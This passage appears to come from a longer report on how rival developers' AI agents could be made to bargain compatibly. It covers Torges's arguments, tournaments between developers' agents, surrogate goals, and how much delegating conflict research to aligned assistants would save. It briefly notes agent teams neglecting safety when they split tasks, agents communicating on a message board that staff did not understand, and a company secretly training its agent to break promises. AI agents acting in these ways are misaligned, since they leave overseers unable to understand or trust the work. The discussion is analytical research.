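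*Intent alignment should not be the goal for AGI x-risk reduction* argues that no AI can resolve conflicts between people because it lacks the consent of everyone affected, and that only democratic procedures can supply that consent. This argument goes too far for ordinary disputes, since companies often accept a private arbitrator without a vote. But they agree on the arbitrator before they know who will win, and they rely on courts or the loser's concern for its reputation to enforce the decision. Companies would need similar arrangements before they could leave their disputes to an AI.

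### Would developers do any better?

If AI systems can't be relied on to find compatible ways to bargain, their developers might do it first. Torges thinks developers have an unusual advantage because they know less. A very capable AI could work out how much its principal would gain under each possible agreement and hold out for the best one. Today's developers can't tell which terms would favour them decades from now, but they can see that a war between their systems would be terrible for everyone, so they may accept any reasonable agreement. He also expects human psychology to help, because most people care more about avoiding a catastrophe than about getting a slightly larger share of an enormous gain.

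This advantage may not last. In October 2026, Meta and OpenAI together sent most of the shopping agents in a sample of web traffic, so each can already predict that rules favouring buyers will favour its customers. Having so few companies makes an agreement easier to negotiate, but every year of deployment makes it clearer who would win and who would lose. If Torges is right about ignorance, waiting by itself makes the negotiation harder.

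Developers could choose compatible training methods, or build a single system together so that it would have no other system to bargain with. Torges prefers a joint system for its effect on conflict but suspects that developers will find compatible systems easier to arrange. An agreement on compatibility would also be largely self-enforcing, because a developer would generally gain nothing by switching to an incompatible method once the others had adopted compatible ones.

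That comparison works for rules that only coordinate agents, such as how to format an offer or when a negotiation ends. But a company might gain by secretly training its agent to break a promise, so the most valuable rules may need enforcement. Competition law is another obstacle, because an agreement between rivals on how their agents bargain over prices could easily become a cartel. Torges lists competition law as a question for further work.

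In his simple model, agreement is likely if one developer moves first and the others can see what it has done, because they gain by adapting to it. In a close race, developers may all settle on their designs before seeing anyone else's. Developers might also find compatible designs by trial and error, if early systems clash in minor ways and each company adjusts its next version. That is a fairly good case for waiting, but it requires clashes that are visible, limited and frequent enough to learn from.

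Torges suggests that developers deliberately provoke such clashes by training or testing their systems together before release. The copies of Claude that fought over a Python program were a start, but one company had made all of them. A tournament between several developers' agents could reveal incompatible habits that no company would find by testing only its own systems. Developers could hold one before anyone builds superintelligence or solves alignment.

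### What AI researchers can already do

AI systems already do some safety research. In August 2026, Anthropic reported that its automated alignment researchers, which are AI agents, had mitigated all ten failures they targeted. Someone who argued in 2021 that AI would soon be able to do this work has been at least partly right.

But ten out of ten measures how well agents deal with failures once somebody has identified them. At OpenAI in July, staff saw agents using a message board and didn't understand what it meant, so they wouldn't have known to assign the problem to an automated researcher. Mitigating a failure is also easier when one developer can change the model and run the test again. If two companies' agents fail to reach an agreement, neither company can retrain both agents.

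Automated research is most promising where the answer is easy to check. An AI could search for equilibria in thousands of bargaining games, look for flaws in a protocol, or write the software for a tournament, and other researchers could verify much of the result. A claim that one standard of fairness is best for everybody would be harder to check, and a company would have good reason to distrust it if it came from a competitor's AI.

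Clifton and colleagues think aligned assistants could plausibly do technical research on conflict drastically faster than people can, and they recommend putting less effort into questions that can wait for such assistants. They would rather people work out how to use the assistants without letting them make irreversible mistakes. One proposal is a manual that advises supervisors of early aligned systems on which kinds of reasoning about threats and commitments to encourage and which to stop. An assistant could help improve the manual, but its supervisors would need a decent version before giving the assistant any authority to bargain.

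Another of the center's ideas, the surrogate goal, shows how much the order can matter. A surrogate goal is a harmless thing that an agent treats as valuable, so that anyone threatening the agent can target that instead. Clifton gives the example of threatening to simulate clouds. If the threat fails and the other side carries it out, the result is pointless computing instead of real harm. But the other side has to know about the surrogate goal and believe in it when choosing what to threaten, so an aligned AI that invents the idea during a crisis may be too late to use it.

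### How much time would delegation save?

Suppose people would need 24 months to make rival companies' agents compatible, with 12 months spent on research and 12 on getting the companies to agree on a design and install it. If aligned AI could do the research ten times as fast but couldn't speed up the rest, the programme would take 1.2 + 12 = 13.2 months, compared with 2.4 months if all the work were research. Making the research a hundred times as fast would save only about another month.

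These figures are invented. AI might speed up the negotiations too, by drafting proposals, finding trades that benefit both sides, and updating old software. But companies can hardly rely on their agents to negotiate the rules that will make those agents trustworthy to each other. They would need people, or a system they all already trusted, to approve the result.

Soto personally estimates a 65% chance that aligned AIs won't solve catastrophic conflict by themselves. The 35% chance that they will solve it reduces the expected value of today's work by about a third. Cotton-Barratt's comparisons between early and late work often involved factors of three or ten, so a discount of this size would seldom decide which is better. Early work wouldn't necessarily succeed in the cases where aligned AIs don't solve the problem, but Soto thinks it could make a big difference there by setting better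 incentives for future agents, or by giving them ways to cooperate that they couldn't create for themselves.

The discount also depends on the type of work. It should be much larger for a theorem that an aligned AI could prove in an afternoon than for an agreement that companies must have in place before their agents interact.

### The researchers will be a team too

People who delegate this research will probably give it to many agents at once, as Anthropic already does with tens of thousands of agents on its internal platform. The delegation argument assumes that each agent is aligned, but the team experiments showed that agents that behave fairly well alone can neglect safety when they divide the work. One agent might design a bargaining protocol, another might prove that it works under certain assumptions, and a third might build it, without any of them checking whether those assumptions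 hold for the companies that will use it.

Some work on single-principal systems therefore has to come before delegation. Remedies such as a safety lead would be harder to test on research than on the sepsis task, where the researchers could count the cases the finished program missed. No comparable records exist for testing a protocol meant to prevent conflicts between future AI systems, so a team could overlook a serious fault and still produce work that looked complete.
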